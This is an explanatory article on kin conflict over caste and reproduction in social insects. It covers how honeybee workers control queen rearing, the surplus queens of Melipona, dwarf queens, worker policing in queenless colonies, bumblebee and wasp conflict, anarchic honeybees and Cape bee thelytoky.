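Only about one in 10,000 female honeybee larvae becomes a queen, less than 1/5,000 of the predicted share. Bourke and Ratnieks (1999) argue in *Kin conflict over caste determination in social Hymenoptera* that where there is conflict over caste, a colony can regulate its castes for the common good only if developing females lose control over which caste they join.

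### How honeybee workers keep control

Honeybee workers rear queens in a few large cells that protrude vertically from the comb. They give each larva in these cells more royal jelly, a glandular secretion, than she can eat. Larvae in the smaller worker cells get less food and a different mixture. Colonies rear queens when they prepare to swarm or when the old queen is failing. If she dies, they can enlarge worker cells to make emergency queens.

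Workers may also refuse to rear any queens. In an experiment reported in *Social and nutritional factors controlling the growth of honey bee (Apis mellifera)*, caged workers without pollen rejected every larva that researchers offered them for queen rearing. Workers fed a paste of 90 per cent pollen had accepted 72 per cent of the larvae they were offered by the third day.

According to *Diet and Cell Size Both Affect Queen-Worker Differentiation through DNA Methylation*, researchers in the 1950s found that honeybee worker larvae up to three days old could still become virtually normal queens if moved to queen cells. Those moved after three and a half days became only intermediates between queens and workers.

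Bumblebee workers also seem to influence caste through food. Penn State reports that when researchers gave workers juvenile hormone, the workers passed it to larvae as they fed them, and larvae that received more of it were more likely to become queens.

### Is there a special ingredient in royal jelly?

Since the 1890s, biologists have looked for a substance in royal jelly that turns a larva into a queen. One candidate was the protein royalactin. Maleszka (2018), in *Beyond Royalactin and a master inducer explanation of phenotypic plasticity*, argues that no single dietary component could account for such a complex change in development. A simpler objection, noted in *Development and evolution of caste dimorphism in honeybees*, is that worker larvae also eat royalactin.

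The amount of food a larva gets may matter more than any one ingredient. *Diet quantity influences caste determination in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Slater, Yocum and Bowsher, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which larvae were reared on nine diets with different proportions of protein and sugar, each given in eight amounts from 160 to 370 microlitres. All larvae received 110 microlitres over the first five days, so the amounts differed only from the sixth day. The researchers then weighed the adults, measured their heads, jaws and a leg segment, and compared them with ordinary queens and workers.

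None of the 29 bees fed the smallest amount of food grouped with the queens, but 19 of the 33 fed the largest fixed amount did, as did all 20 in an extra group that could eat as much as they liked. The proportions of protein and sugar had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for quantity.

Royal jelly may still matter, because every diet contained it. Slater and colleagues also classified bees by size and shape rather than by their ovaries, so some of their "queens" might not have been able to breed as queens do. This uncertainty affects their claim that extra food late in development can produce queen traits, which conflicts with the three-day limit. Perhaps the royal jelly in the early diet kept the larvae able to become queens for longer than a worker's diet in the hive would.

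Yang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *The Ontogeny and Dietary Differences in Queen and Worker Castes*, found more protein and amino acids in the food of queen larvae than in that of worker larvae in an Asian honeybee. The model in *Development and evolution of caste dimorphism in honeybees* includes both the quality and the quantity of food. Less sugar early on lowers a worker larva's juvenile hormone and destroys many of her developing egg tubes, and less food later limits her growth.

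The cell in which a future queen grows also affects her development. Fang, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Queen cell architecture shapes honey bee queen development*, found that queen-cell wax is less dense and more pliable than worker-cell wax, and melts at a higher temperature. They kept queen larvae for seven days in 172 cells capped with either queen-cell or worker-cell wax. Larvae under worker-cell wax died more often, and the survivors became smaller queens, according to Nature Asia's *Newly identified ‘queen cell builders’ shape honeybee royalty* (2026). Science News Explores' *Surprise! Wax seems key in turning honeybee larvae into queens* reports that the properties of the cell's walls seem to help a larva become a queen.

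However, as the beekeeping site The Apiarist explains, the researchers changed the wax just before the larvae pupated, when they were already living on royal jelly. The experiment therefore shows that queens need the right cell to grow well, but not that wax turns a worker larva into a queen. Still, it adds wax to the ways workers control queen rearing. The team also described a group of young workers with unusually warm bodies that build queen cells and modify the wax.

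A larva's own genes may also be in conflict. In a colony with ten fathers, another female larva has a 0.5 probability of sharing a gene copy that the first larva inherited from the queen, but only a 0.1 probability of sharing one inherited from the first larva's father. Selection on genes from the father should therefore favour becoming a queen more strongly than selection on genes from the queen. *Intragenomic conflict associated with extreme phenotypic plasticity in queen-worker caste determination* (Bresnahan, Mahony and colleagues, 2025) links honeybee caste to this kind of conflict.

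### Melipona: identical cells and too many queens

Workers of the stingless bee genus *Melipona* have much less control over which larvae become queens. They stock each cell with all the food a larva will need and seal it as soon as the queen has laid an egg in it. Queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical cells on the same amount of food.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that up to 20 per cent of *Melipona* females become queens, although a colony needs only one or two a year. *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* (Ferreira, Alves and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower average of 9.65 per cent across 21 *Melipona* species, compared with 0.07 per cent in honeybees and the stingless bees whose workers control caste through food. These other stingless bees face the same risk of losing their queen but produce far fewer spares, which counts against an older explanation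 that spare queens insure the colony against that loss.

The original model predicts that 14 to 20 per cent of *Melipona* females become queens, depending on how many males are workers' sons. This is about twice the observed figure. The model assumed that a colony turning 20 per cent of its females into queens would lose 20 per cent of its output. Ferreira and colleagues noticed that the loss is greater, because a colony has to replace its dead workers before it can grow. In their data, a worker stocks an average of 0.049 new cells each day and has a 2.45 per cent daily chance of dying. Even if every female became a worker, 54 per cent of them would only replace the dead. The colony's growth depends on the other 46 per cent, so turning 20 per cent of all females into queens cuts growth by about 44 per cent.

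With this larger loss, the model predicts that 9.97 per cent of females should become queens. The observed average in the eight species with enough data was 8.39 per cent. That is a close fit for this kind of theory, though the prediction has a wide margin (4.91 to 13.48 per cent). The model uses one average rate of cell building for all eight species, so it cannot yet explain why one *Melipona* species rears more queens than another.

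Surplus queens do not work and cannot found a colony alone. Workers kill most of them soon after they emerge and drive out or imprison others. A few may find a place in another colony. *Stingless bee classification and biology (Hymenoptera, Apidae)* describes unmated *Melipona* queens entering nests that have lost their own queen, at least where beekeepers keep many colonies together.

### Do genes pick the queens?

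In 1950 the geneticist Warwick Kerr proposed that two genes determine caste in *Melipona*. Each gene has two versions, and only a female with both versions of each gene can become a queen. A queen's eggs therefore carry one of four combinations, with equal probability if the genes are inherited independently. Her mate's sperm all carry the same combination. Only one of her four combinations differs from his at both genes, so a quarter of her daughters can become queens.

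Colonies in very good condition produce up to about 25 per cent queens, but most produce fewer. Kerr later modified the hypothesis, proposing that a quarter of females can become queens, but only if they are well fed. *Epigenetic modifications and their relation to caste and sex determination* calls this combination of genes and food, acting through juvenile hormone, the most accepted explanation, but nobody has identified the two genes. Ribeiro (2006), in *Miniature queens in stingless bees*, cites experiments in which juvenile hormone applied to *Melipona* larvae produced queens. These experiments show that the hormone is part of the process, but they don't show that genes start it.

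Something in the food may also influence caste. *10-hydroxy-2E-decenoic acid (10HDA) does not promote caste differentiation in Melipona scutellaris* reports that a fatty acid from royal jelly made no difference. However, *Characterization of antennal sensilla, larvae morphology and olfactory genes of Melipona scutellaris* cites evidence that a compound from nurse workers' glands affects queen development when added to larval food, and *Fungal diversity in larval diets of Melipona interrupta* suggests a role for fungi. If nurses affect caste this way, larvae do not fully control it. But workers who could adjust the number of queens precisely would have little reason to rear so many and then kill them.

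### Dwarf queens

*Schwarziana quadripunctata*, a stingless bee from Brazil, raises queens in large cells with extra food, but some females raised in worker cells also become queens. For *Working-class royalty* (2005), Wenseleers, Ratnieks and colleagues opened 90 combs from 19 colonies and identified the queens heading 54 colonies.

| | Workers | Dwarf queens | Normal queens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females found in the combs | 11,495 | 68 | 11 |
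| Average dry weight as pupae | 5.08 mg | 5.40 mg | 14.32 mg |
| Colonies headed | none | 12 | 42 |

Dwarfs made up 86 per cent of the queens reared but only 22 per cent of those heading colonies. Taken at face value, these figures mean a normal queen was about 20 times as likely as a dwarf to head a colony, though a difference in lifespan could explain part of the gap.

The simplest alternative is that workers produce dwarf queens by accidentally overfilling cells. This might be possible, since 5 per cent of larvae given 140 per cent of a worker's ration became queens in an earlier experiment. But the dwarfs weighed about the same as workers, and mistakes would not be expected to head a fifth of all colonies. Ribeiro raises a better objection, that the dwarfs' food might differ in quality, since protein content varies up to 70-fold between cells. Dwarfs appeared at random positions in the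 comb, however, so workers were at least not rearing them in a special area.

Workers often kill dwarf queens and keep normal queens in wax prisons for later use. In one *Schwarziana* colony, they imprisoned the single normal queen and killed all 11 dwarfs. The evidence is stronger for a related bee, *Plebeia remota*, whose workers had imprisoned 63 of 68 normal queens but only two of ten dwarfs. Dwarfs are less fertile than normal queens in *Schwarziana*, but in *P. remota* they lay as many eggs, so it is not obvious why workers of that species prefer the larger queens.

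Ribeiro counts at least three separate origins of dwarf queens among stingless bees, which suggests that larvae can repeatedly evolve ways around food control. In two other genera, a larva becomes a queen by biting through the wall of her cell and eating her neighbour's food. In *Plebeia mosquito*, the most extreme case, about 40 per cent of the females in worker cells had become dwarf queens. This is twice the predicted maximum for a colony whose queen mated once, but the sample came from only three colonies.

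*Melipona* may have started out the same way. Once small queens greatly outnumbered large ones, large queens would rarely have inherited a swarm, and workers would have gained little by building special cells to raise them.

### Prevention and killing

By controlling a larva's food, workers can prevent an unwanted queen before the colony spends resources on rearing her. A honeybee larva on a small ration grows into a worker, and the colony gets her labour. *Melipona* workers kill a surplus queen after they have built and stocked her cell, when the colony has already lost the worker she could have been. According to Ferreira and colleagues' figures, rearing 9.65 per cent of females as queens slows a colony's growth by about a fifth, and killing those queens recovers none of the lost growth.

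Killing young queens also creates little selection for *Melipona* larvae to become workers. The colony has the same number of places to fill however many queens die, so each young queen's average chance of filling one stays the same. In *Schwarziana*, workers mostly kill dwarf queens, which leaves more places for normal queens. A larva in a worker cell therefore gains much less by becoming a queen, and selection should favour fewer attempts over generations. Wenseleers and colleagues describe the same kind of acquiescence in laying workers. In larvae, it could explain why only 0.6 per cent of *Schwarziana* females in worker cells become queens.

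Biologists have not recorded dwarf queens in honeybees. Larvae fed a worker's ration may be unable to develop into queens, or small queens may have done so badly in the past that selection removed the tendency to become one.

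## What happens when the queen dies or the colony nears its end?

Honeybee workers can also replace a queen, because they control what larvae are fed. According to Penn State Extension's *An Introduction to Queen Honey Bee Development*, queens can live for seven years or more, but their output typically declines after the first year or two. Workers often rear a successor while a failing queen is still alive, but if a queen dies suddenly, they have to raise an emergency queen from a worker larva.

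### How honeybees replace a queen

Tofilski and Czekońska (2004), in *Emergency queen rearing in honeybee colonies with brood of known age*, followed this process in four colonies. They confined each queen to a fresh comb every day for eight days, so they knew the age of all the young brood, then removed her and inspected the combs daily. Workers had begun turning worker cells into queen cells by the next day in two colonies and by the day after in the other two, so they must notice a queen's absence within a day or two. The table combines these observations with estimates for the later steps from American Bee Journal (2019).

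| Days after the queen's loss | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Workers start the first queen cells |
| 6–7 | Workers seal most of the cells |
| 11–16, mostly 13 | Young queens emerge |
| 18–23 | The surviving queen finishes mating |
| 21–29 | She begins to lay |

On average, each colony started about 33 queen cells and sealed 27, and 13 queens emerged. Workers or newly emerged queens destroyed the other cells. A queen cuts a small hole in the side of a rival's cell and sometimes stings the occupant, while workers make a larger hole and pull the contents out.

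When workers choose a larva to raise as a new queen, an older one will become a queen sooner, but a younger one may become a better queen. Pan, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *The Honey Bee Colony's Criterion for Candidate Selection*, gave eight queenless colonies combs of unrelated larvae aged one to four days. Workers built the first queen cells around one-day-old larvae. They sealed significantly more cells containing one-day-old larvae than three-day-old larvae, and none containing four-day-old larvae. Queens reared from the youngest larvae had higher activity in three genes linked to ovary development, but they were no heavier and had no more egg tubes, so their advantage may be small.

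In Tofilski and Czekońska's colonies, by contrast, cells built around the youngest brood were the most likely to be lost. Queens from older brood emerged first and may have killed their younger rivals, although nobody saw who destroyed the cells.

Kinship seems to matter little when honey bee workers choose larvae to raise as replacement queens. *Honey bees consider larval nutritional status rather than genetic relatedness* reports that workers choose larvae by how well fed they are. This fits Bourke's view that workers cannot pick out their own full sisters.

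### When the replacement fails

A young queen may die on her mating flight, too late for the colony to raise another. The old queen's last eggs hatch after three days, and workers can make good queens only from larvae up to about three days old, so they have about six days after the old queen's death to start a useful queen cell. Tofilski and Czekońska saw a second burst of cell-building on day nine, but by then even the youngest brood was at least nine days old. If the new queen dies around day 20, only sealed brood and adults remain, and biologists call such a colony hopelessly queenless.

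In a honeybee colony left without a queen, some workers develop their ovaries and lay unfertilised eggs. The delay varies widely. In *Producing eggs from a single worker honey bee*, Harbo kept workers from four colonies in cages of 25. Workers from two colonies began laying after about nine days, those from a third after 12 days, and those from the fourth after 25 days. In the Asian honeybee *Apis cerana*, 15 per cent of workers had active ovaries four days after researchers removed the queen, and 40 per cent after six, according to *Worker policing and worker reproduction in Apis cerana* (2001). Western honeybees in a full hive usually take longer. American Bee Journal warns beekeepers to expect laying workers soon after five weeks, and sometimes earlier. The old queen's brood probably causes part of the delay, since its pheromones also inhibit workers and the last of it takes about three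 weeks to mature.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Queen Loss Remodels Brain Dopamine and Hormonal Pathways During Worker Ovary Activation*, studied what changes inside these workers. They put newly emerged, marked bees into three colonies with queens and three queenless colonies where workers were already laying. Two weeks later they collected the marked bees and sorted them by the state of their ovaries. In the queenless colonies, bees with fully active ovaries had more dopamine in their brains than bees with inactive ones. But among bees with inactive ovaries, dopamine levels were the same with or without a queen. The rise in dopamine therefore seems to accompany ovary growth rather than being an automatic response to losing the queen.

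Several genes in the pathway of 20-hydroxyecdysone, a hormone involved in moulting and reproduction, were already more active in the inactive ovaries of queenless bees than in those of bees with a queen. This may prepare the ovary to develop before any growth is visible. However, the study cannot show cause. It measured the activity of hormone-related genes, not the hormones themselves, and had only three pooled samples per group. One experiment that fed dopamine to workers found more active ovaries, but another found no effect.

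### The end of policing

Workers gain nothing by laying eggs if other workers keep eating them. Miller and Ratnieks (2001), in *The timing of worker reproduction and breakdown of policing behaviour*, removed the queens from colonies, added eggs every week to see how many survived, and dissected samples of workers. Over four weeks, workers generally removed more eggs at first, and then fewer, or no more than before. This change closely matched the growth of the workers' ovaries and the start of laying. Châline dates the breakdown of policing in these colonies to the second and third weeks. By about the fourth week, a comb of male-sized cells held hundreds of worker-laid eggs.

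The early rise in egg-eating may reflect competition over who lays first, since a worker can still gain by replacing another worker's egg with her own. But *Reproductive competition in queenless honey bee colonies* reports that laying workers had much more developed ovaries than workers that ate eggs, so many of the egg-eaters were not ready to lay in the cells they emptied.

Relatedness explains why policing should eventually stop in a colony without a queen. While the queen is alive, policing replaces the workers' nephews with brothers, who are more closely related to them. Once she is gone, a worker will also lay the next egg in an emptied cell. A worker who does not lay then gains nothing by removing an egg, and she loses a nephew if the replacement is laid too late to mature.

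A queenless colony has little time to raise males. A male honeybee takes about 24 days to develop, so an egg laid in the fourth week yields an adult in the seventh or eighth. Workers live for only about 30 days in summer, and the colony is no longer producing new ones. One of Châline's queenless colonies had only about 200 workers left after 67 days.

*Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)* (Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, 2004) describes a colony that never stopped policing, and a second queenless colony set up from the same mother colony. On average, 12.6 per cent of the workers sampled had fully active ovaries, which is normal for queenless colonies, but the colonies reared no larvae. Of 58 eggs that appeared in the combs, 37 disappeared within an hour and the rest within 20 hours. Workers also ate most of the queen-laid eggs that researchers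 added. The second colony was made up of a new generation of workers with the same mother, so the behaviour was probably inherited, though the evidence comes from a single family.

In these colonies, policing can continue after workers start laying. *A. cerana* workers also keep eating one another's eggs after laying begins in a queenless colony. A minority of workers may be enough to sustain this, because one worker can destroy an egg that all the others would have spared.

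Most orphaned colonies rear a last batch of males, sometimes more than 6,000, before they die. *Drones Do Not Drift between Nests in a Wild Population* explains that these males tend to be small because workers lay in every available cell, and most cells are worker-sized. According to Macquarie University's *New research provides evolutionary snapshot of surprisingly altruistic bees*, a 2013 study by Nicholas Naeger and colleagues found more selfish behaviour in queenless colonies but no decline in altruism. Bees became generalists that maintained and defended the nest as well as laying eggs. This counts against the equilibrium model of worker laying, which assumes that layers do no other work.

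### Laying in a foreign colony

Every healthy colony that swarms also goes through a short period without a laying queen. The old queen leaves with the swarm, and her daughter replaces her. The workers left behind then gain less from helping, because a sister's offspring are only half as closely related to them as the sister herself.

*Swarming Generates Rebel Workers in Honeybees* found that workers reared during this gap differ from those reared with a queen present. They have more egg tubes and smaller glands for making brood food, and they lay more eggs. They are also more likely to enter other colonies and lay there, according to Science News' *Rebel honeybee workers lay eggs when their queen is away*.

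Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe workers of two Asian honeybees, *Apis florea* and *A. cerana*, that target queenless colonies in particular, laying eggs in unrelated ones where policing has stopped. A worker loses little by laying elsewhere, because her sons would hardly ever survive in her own colony. In *A. cerana*, researchers found no workers' sons among 652 male pupae from four colonies with queens. *Worker policing in the bee Apis florea* (2001) likewise found only the queen's sons in four colonies.

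A worker also gains more from an egg that survives in a foreign nest. At home, her son would usually displace a brother, so her net gain in relatedness would be 0.25 (0.5 − 0.25). In an unrelated colony, he displaces an unrelated male, so she gains the full 0.5. The hosts lose because they spend their last weeks rearing a stranger's son instead of a nephew.

The timing must be difficult, though. The visitor has to arrive after the hosts have stopped policing, or they will eat her egg, but while enough of them are left to rear her son.

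### The bumblebee competition phase

A colony of the buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, lasts only one season, so its workers have a last chance to breed even if the queen stays healthy. The queen mates once and has about 100 to 300 workers. At first she lays only fertilised eggs. Biologists call the day she lays her first male egg the switch point, and the day workers' eggs first appear the competition point. In the competition phase that follows, the queen and workers attack one another and eat eggs, and workers sometimes kill the queen.

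For *Reproductive conflict in bumblebees and the evolution of worker policing*, Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012) marked every bee in ten colonies, watched and filmed egg-laying during this phase, and calculated hourly rates.

| | Eggs laid per colony per hour | Worker-laid eggs eaten per colony per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| All workers together | 2.62 | 1.45 |

Workers laid 69 per cent of the eggs, but two-thirds of these disappeared within 20 minutes and only 4 per cent were left after two hours. The queen's eggs were hardly ever eaten. In an incubator, 58 per cent of workers' male eggs hatched, compared with 61 per cent of the queen's, so poor health does not explain the difference.

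The rates in the table have bees eating more worker-laid eggs than workers laid, which they could not do for long. These rates come from short periods of observation and are imprecise. Zanette and colleagues treated colonies where this happened as having no surviving worker-laid eggs, and estimated that 6.9 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived overall. At that survival rate, workers should have produced 13 per cent of the males. In genetic tests, the share was reasonably close to this, at about 10 per cent of male larvae and 9 per cent of adult males.

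Earlier studies had found fewer workers' sons, and Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Existing Factors Directly Affecting the Reproduction of Bumblebees*, put their share of males at 5 per cent in colonies with a queen. But *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* found, as its title indicates, that workers produce most of the males in a Central American species.

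*B. terrestris* queens mate only once, so workers have no genetic reason to favour the queen's sons over other workers' sons. Workers probably eat each other's eggs to make room for their own. Of the 22 workers seen eating eggs, 17 had active ovaries, compared with 36 of 96 other workers. The five egg-eaters with inactive ovaries may have been preparing to lay later.

Biologists disagree about what starts the competition phase. Some propose that workers respond to the queen's switch to male eggs, which signals that the colony will soon stop producing workers. However, Bloch (1999), in *Regulation of queen-worker conflict in bumble-bee (Bombus terrestris) colonies*, found that the timing of the switch explained only 22 per cent of the variation in when competition began. In some colonies, competition began before the switch. Its timing was more closely linked to the transition to rearing young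 queens (a correlation of 0.79, or about 62 per cent of the variation).

This would make sense if workers wait until the colony has begun to rear their sisters as queens. Workers are related to their full sisters by 0.75, so they could lose more by disrupting the colony before then than they would gain from sons. However, an experiment cited by Zanette and colleagues found that worker reproduction did the colony little or no harm. The two events could also be correlated because both depend on something else, such as the queen's age or condition.

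### Why wasp workers may kill their mother

Vespine wasp colonies in temperate climates are also annual, and the benefits of policing decline over the season. Policing can help a young colony grow, but a colony near its end no longer needs more workers. If the queen has mated once, relatedness then favours sparing a nephew over rearing another brother. This could explain why Bonckaert and colleagues found more workers' sons in the more complete Saxon wasp nests.

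A living queen may still stand in the way by eating workers' eggs. Killing her removes this obstacle, but it also ends the production of young queens. Suppose that a colony can rear a fixed number of further offspring, and that a fraction *f* of them will be young queens if the mother lives. If she has mated once and lays all the eggs, a worker's average relatedness to this brood is

0.75*f* + 0.25(1 − *f*) = 0.25 + 0.5*f*

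If the workers kill a once-mated queen, all the remaining brood will be workers' sons, related by 0.375 to a worker who lays no eggs herself. That worker benefits from the killing if 0.375 is greater than 0.25 + 0.5*f*, where *f* is the fraction of the remaining brood that would otherwise have been queens, so *f* must be below 25 per cent. If the queen has mated twice, the worker never benefits. A worker who expects to produce a tenth of the males benefits if *f* is below 27.5 per cent under a once-mated queen, or below 10 per cent under a twice-mated one.

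This calculation assumes that a young queen takes no more resources to rear than a male, and it ignores the risk of attacking the mother. But it predicts that workers will kill her late, when she has few daughters left to produce, and mainly where they are closely related to one another.

Kevin Loope tested the second prediction in *Dolichovespula arenaria*, a North American yellowjacket. In *Queen killing is linked to high worker-worker relatedness in a social wasp* (2015), he reported that queen-killing was associated with high relatedness among workers, as predicted. This suggests that workers respond to relatedness within their own nest, whereas Saxon wasps apparently do not when policing eggs. However, the evidence is a correlation and does not show how workers would detect the number of fathers.

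By the same calculation, bumblebees should be good candidates for queen-killing. Their queens mate once and lay almost nothing but male eggs in the competition phase, so *f* is close to zero. Ratnieks and Wenseleers interpret the killings that do occur as a way for workers to stop the queen from eating their eggs. Yet many queens survive well into this phase. One possible reason is that only the attackers take the risk, while every laying worker benefits. Another is that workers would still eat one another's eggs after the queen's death. Such egg-eating by workers accounted for about half the egg losses in Zanette and colleagues' colonies.

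### A failing queen or a changed payoff?

Workers may breed late in the season because the queen is losing her power to stop them, or because they now have more to gain. Colonies that still have a queen are better for telling these explanations apart, because removing a honeybee queen takes away her pheromones and her future offspring at the same time.

Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, filmed eight colonies for 16 hours each, starting in June, when the wasps had begun to rear males and young queens. The researchers left out nests near the end of their cycle. Workers laid about half the male eggs, but 91 per cent of worker-laid eggs disappeared within a day, compared with 4 per cent of the queen's. The queen and the workers each did about half the egg-eating, and both attacked workers while they were laying.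 The queen's position varied considerably among four of the colonies.

| Workers in colony | Queen's layings per hour | Workers' share of all eggs | Attempts to lay that the queen stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2.5 | 31% | 16 of 35 |
| 143 | 2.3 | 65% | 1 of 88 |
| 160 | 2.4 | 24% | 0 of 12 |
| 184 | 0.4 | 94% | 1 of 138 |

The queen in the last colony seems to have been failing. She laid far fewer eggs than the other queens, and workers laid nearly all the eggs in her nest. But hers was also the largest colony, and larger colonies tended to have a higher proportion of worker-laid male eggs. In the colony of 143 workers, the queen was laying at a normal rate, yet workers laid almost two-thirds of the eggs, so workers can lay in large numbers even when the queen is not in decline. Colony size does not fully explain worker laying either, because workers laid only 24 per cent of the eggs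 in the colony of 160.

The bumblebee queen also keeps some power when competition begins. She still lays eggs, and she eats about as many worker-laid eggs as all her workers combined. Her chemical marks still have some effect. Zanette and colleagues moved eggs between wax cells built by queens and by workers, then put the cells into other colonies, most of which had reached the competition phase. Workers destroyed all 24 worker-built cells containing worker-laid eggs, but only 67 to 83 per cent of cells in which the eggs, the wax or both came from a queen. Handling and unfamiliar odours probably caused much of this destruction, since workers destroyed only a third of control cells from their own nest.

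The strongest hint that payoffs affect when workers lay comes from bumblebee workers that move into unrelated colonies. These visitors sometimes lay before the competition point, when the residents do not, even though the residents also eat the visitors' eggs. Both groups live with the same queen, but only the residents lose relatives if early laying harms the colony. This suggests that the residents' early restraint depends on what they would lose by laying, and not only on the strength of the queen, although the visitors may already have had active ovaries when they arrived.

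## How do anarchic honeybees and Cape bees escape control?

Bumblebee workers start to breed beside their queen near the end of the colony's life. Honeybee colonies can live for years, and their workers hardly ever breed beside a healthy queen, but this restraint can fail in two ways. In an anarchic colony, many workers raise sons while their own queen is alive and laying. In South Africa, workers of the Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies and raise daughters there.

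Perhaps one colony in 1,000 to 10,000 is anarchic, and the trait does not spread. But the descendants of a single Cape bee worker have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990.

### Sons beside a living queen

Many beekeepers keep eggs out of the upper part of a hive with a queen excluder, a grid wide enough for workers but too narrow for the queen. Male brood above the grid suggests that workers are laying. Benjamin Oldroyd, a biologist at the University of Sydney, found an anarchic strain through his work with local beekeepers, according to *Queen bees put their workers on ‘the pill’ to stop them reproducing*, an article he co-wrote for The Conversation. He and his colleagues described the first colony in 1994. Its queen had mated with many males, but the daughters of one of them had produced 98 per cent of the workers' sons. In a second Australian colony, described in 1998, the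 daughters of one male had produced 84 to 92 per cent.

A third case came from a novice beekeeper in Widnes, England, who asked an internet newsgroup why there was brood above the queen excluder. Châline, Ratnieks and Burke (2002) analysed this colony of about 30,000 bees with 17 genetic markers in *Anarchy in the UK*. A worker's son can be identified by a gene from her father, but he has only an even chance of inheriting one at any given marker, so a single marker would miss at least half of these sons. Using all 17 markers, the researchers missed about one in 100.

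Of 96 males from above the excluder, the grid that confined the queen, 95 were certainly workers' sons. So were 11 of 24 males from below it, where the queen was laying, which suggests that separation from the queen was not the only reason workers laid.

The workers in the British colony had 16 fathers, and daughters of at least eight of them had sons. At least 19 workers had laid eggs, and the true number is probably much higher. One father had sired only two of the 94 workers sampled, yet his daughters had produced 27 of the 75 males researchers could trace to a particular father. Such large differences between half-sisters in the same nest suggest that the tendency to lay is partly inherited.

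### What anarchic workers do differently

Researchers at the University of Sydney bred a line of anarchic bees, which they maintain by artificial insemination. Oldroyd and Beekman (2008), in *Effects of Selection for Honey Bee Worker Reproduction on Foraging Traits*, report that about a third of the line's ten-day-old workers have active ovaries even when a queen is present. In ordinary colonies the figure is below one in 1,000.

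Workers would gain little from activating their ovaries if other workers ate their eggs. Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2000), in *Evolution of worker sterility in honey-bees (Apis mellifera)*, put eggs from anarchic workers, ordinary workers and queens into both ordinary and anarchic colonies. Few of the ordinary workers' eggs lasted more than two hours. Anarchic workers' eggs survived much better, and in some trials they survived as well as queen-laid eggs. Anarchic colonies also generally removed fewer eggs, even those laid by ordinary workers. Anarchy therefore combines at least three changes: workers activate their ovaries in the presence of a queen, their eggs survive policing better, and the colony polices less.

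Anarchic workers' eggs probably escape policing because they carry something like the queen's mark, but this protection depends on conditions in the colony where they are laid. Researchers split two anarchic colonies so that half of each had no queen and no young brood. Workers in ordinary colonies removed eggs from the queenless halves about as fast as ordinary workers' eggs, while eggs from the halves with a queen lasted much longer. Queenless workers may lay too many eggs to make enough of the mark for all of them, or most of the workers that start laying after the queen is lost may never produce the mark.

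### The genetics of anarchy

Anarchic laying appears to involve several genes. *Four quantitative trait loci that influence worker sterility in the honeybee* (2008) links four regions of the genome to whether workers refrain from laying. In *Towards a molecular definition of worker sterility* (2006), Thompson, Kucharski and colleagues reared anarchic and ordinary workers in the same colonies and found three genes whose activity differed significantly between them. Two of these genes, which make royal jelly proteins, were less active in the heads of anarchic workers, which fits other signs that these bees do less nursing.

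Oldroyd's group later named a gene *Anarchy* after the strain that led them to it. It is more than twice as active in workers with inactive ovaries as in those with active ones, and its activity predicts the state of a worker's ovaries with almost 90 per cent accuracy. Exposure to a queen increases the gene's activity. When the researchers altered this activity, they found that *Anarchy* interacts with *Buffy*, a gene that regulates programmed cell death. *Anarchy* is also active in degenerating eggs. Queen pheromone therefore seems to work by making workers' eggs die early in development.

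The Conversation compares this mechanism to a contraceptive pill that the queen controls. But the mechanism does not show whether the pheromone is a form of control, because selection could also have produced it in workers that benefit from responding to an honest signal. It also does not explain how anarchic workers' eggs escape policing.

### Why anarchy stays rare

Relatedness partly explains why anarchy does not spread, even though a worker who can raise sons beside her queen seems to have a great advantage over her sisters. If all the layers have the same father, each is more closely related to the others' sons (0.375) than to her brothers (0.25). If the layers are divided equally between two fathers, her average relatedness to the others' sons equals her relatedness to the brothers they replace, and with more fathers it is lower. The first Australian colony was close to the one-father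 case. In the British colony, Châline and colleagues calculated that workers from the laying groups were related to all the colony's males by an average of 0.208, which is less than 0.25, so as a group they lost by the change.

That does not give any single worker a reason to stop laying, because she is still more closely related to her own sons than to anyone else's. Worker laying also benefits the males that mated with the queen, because her sons carry none of their genes but the workers' sons can. Châline and colleagues compare anarchy to a selfish gene that spreads while harming the colony that carries it. They expect that other genes would soon evolve to restore policing, but they still regard the rarity of anarchy as a puzzle.

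Another part of the answer is that anarchic bees work less. *Measuring the cost of worker reproduction in honeybees* (Dampney, Barron and Oldroyd, 2004) found a small but significant drop in their rate of work. Oldroyd and Beekman put 2,000 marked workers of each type into an ordinary colony, then repeated the trial with another colony. The first anarchic workers to forage averaged 13.4 days old in one trial and 8.3 in the other, compared with 9.9 and 7.3 for ordinary bees. At the end, more than twice as many anarchic workers as ordinary ones were still in the hive and had probably never foraged. The anarchic workers that did forage brought back normal loads.

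These disadvantages fall on the colony and are modest compared with what a successful layer gains, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The number of genes involved may also matter. If anarchy requires several variants together, a queen who mates with ten or more ordinary males will rarely have many daughters with the full set.

### How an unfertilised egg becomes a daughter

Unlike anarchic workers, unmated Cape bee workers can have daughters. A beekeeper, G. W. Onions, reported this ability, called thelytoky, in 1912. *Viable Triploid Honey Bees* (Oldroyd, Aamidor and colleagues, 2018) describes how it differs from normal reproduction.

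1. A worker's egg starts with two sets of chromosomes. When she lays it, the egg is partway through meiosis, the pair of divisions that halves the number of sets.
2. The first division separates the members of each chromosome pair. The second splits both products again, which leaves four nuclei with one set each.
3. In an ordinary honeybee egg, three of the four nuclei degenerate. The remaining one fuses with a sperm nucleus to form a female, or develops alone into a male.
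4. In a Cape worker's egg, the two central nuclei fuse as if one of them were a sperm. The egg now has two sets of chromosomes, both from the mother, and develops into a female.

The two central nuclei come from different products of the first division, so between them they keep both of the mother's versions of most genes, and the daughter is nearly her clone. They usually keep both versions of the sex-determining gene too, and having two different versions makes the daughter female. A bee with two identical versions develops into an abnormal male, which workers eat while it is a young larva.

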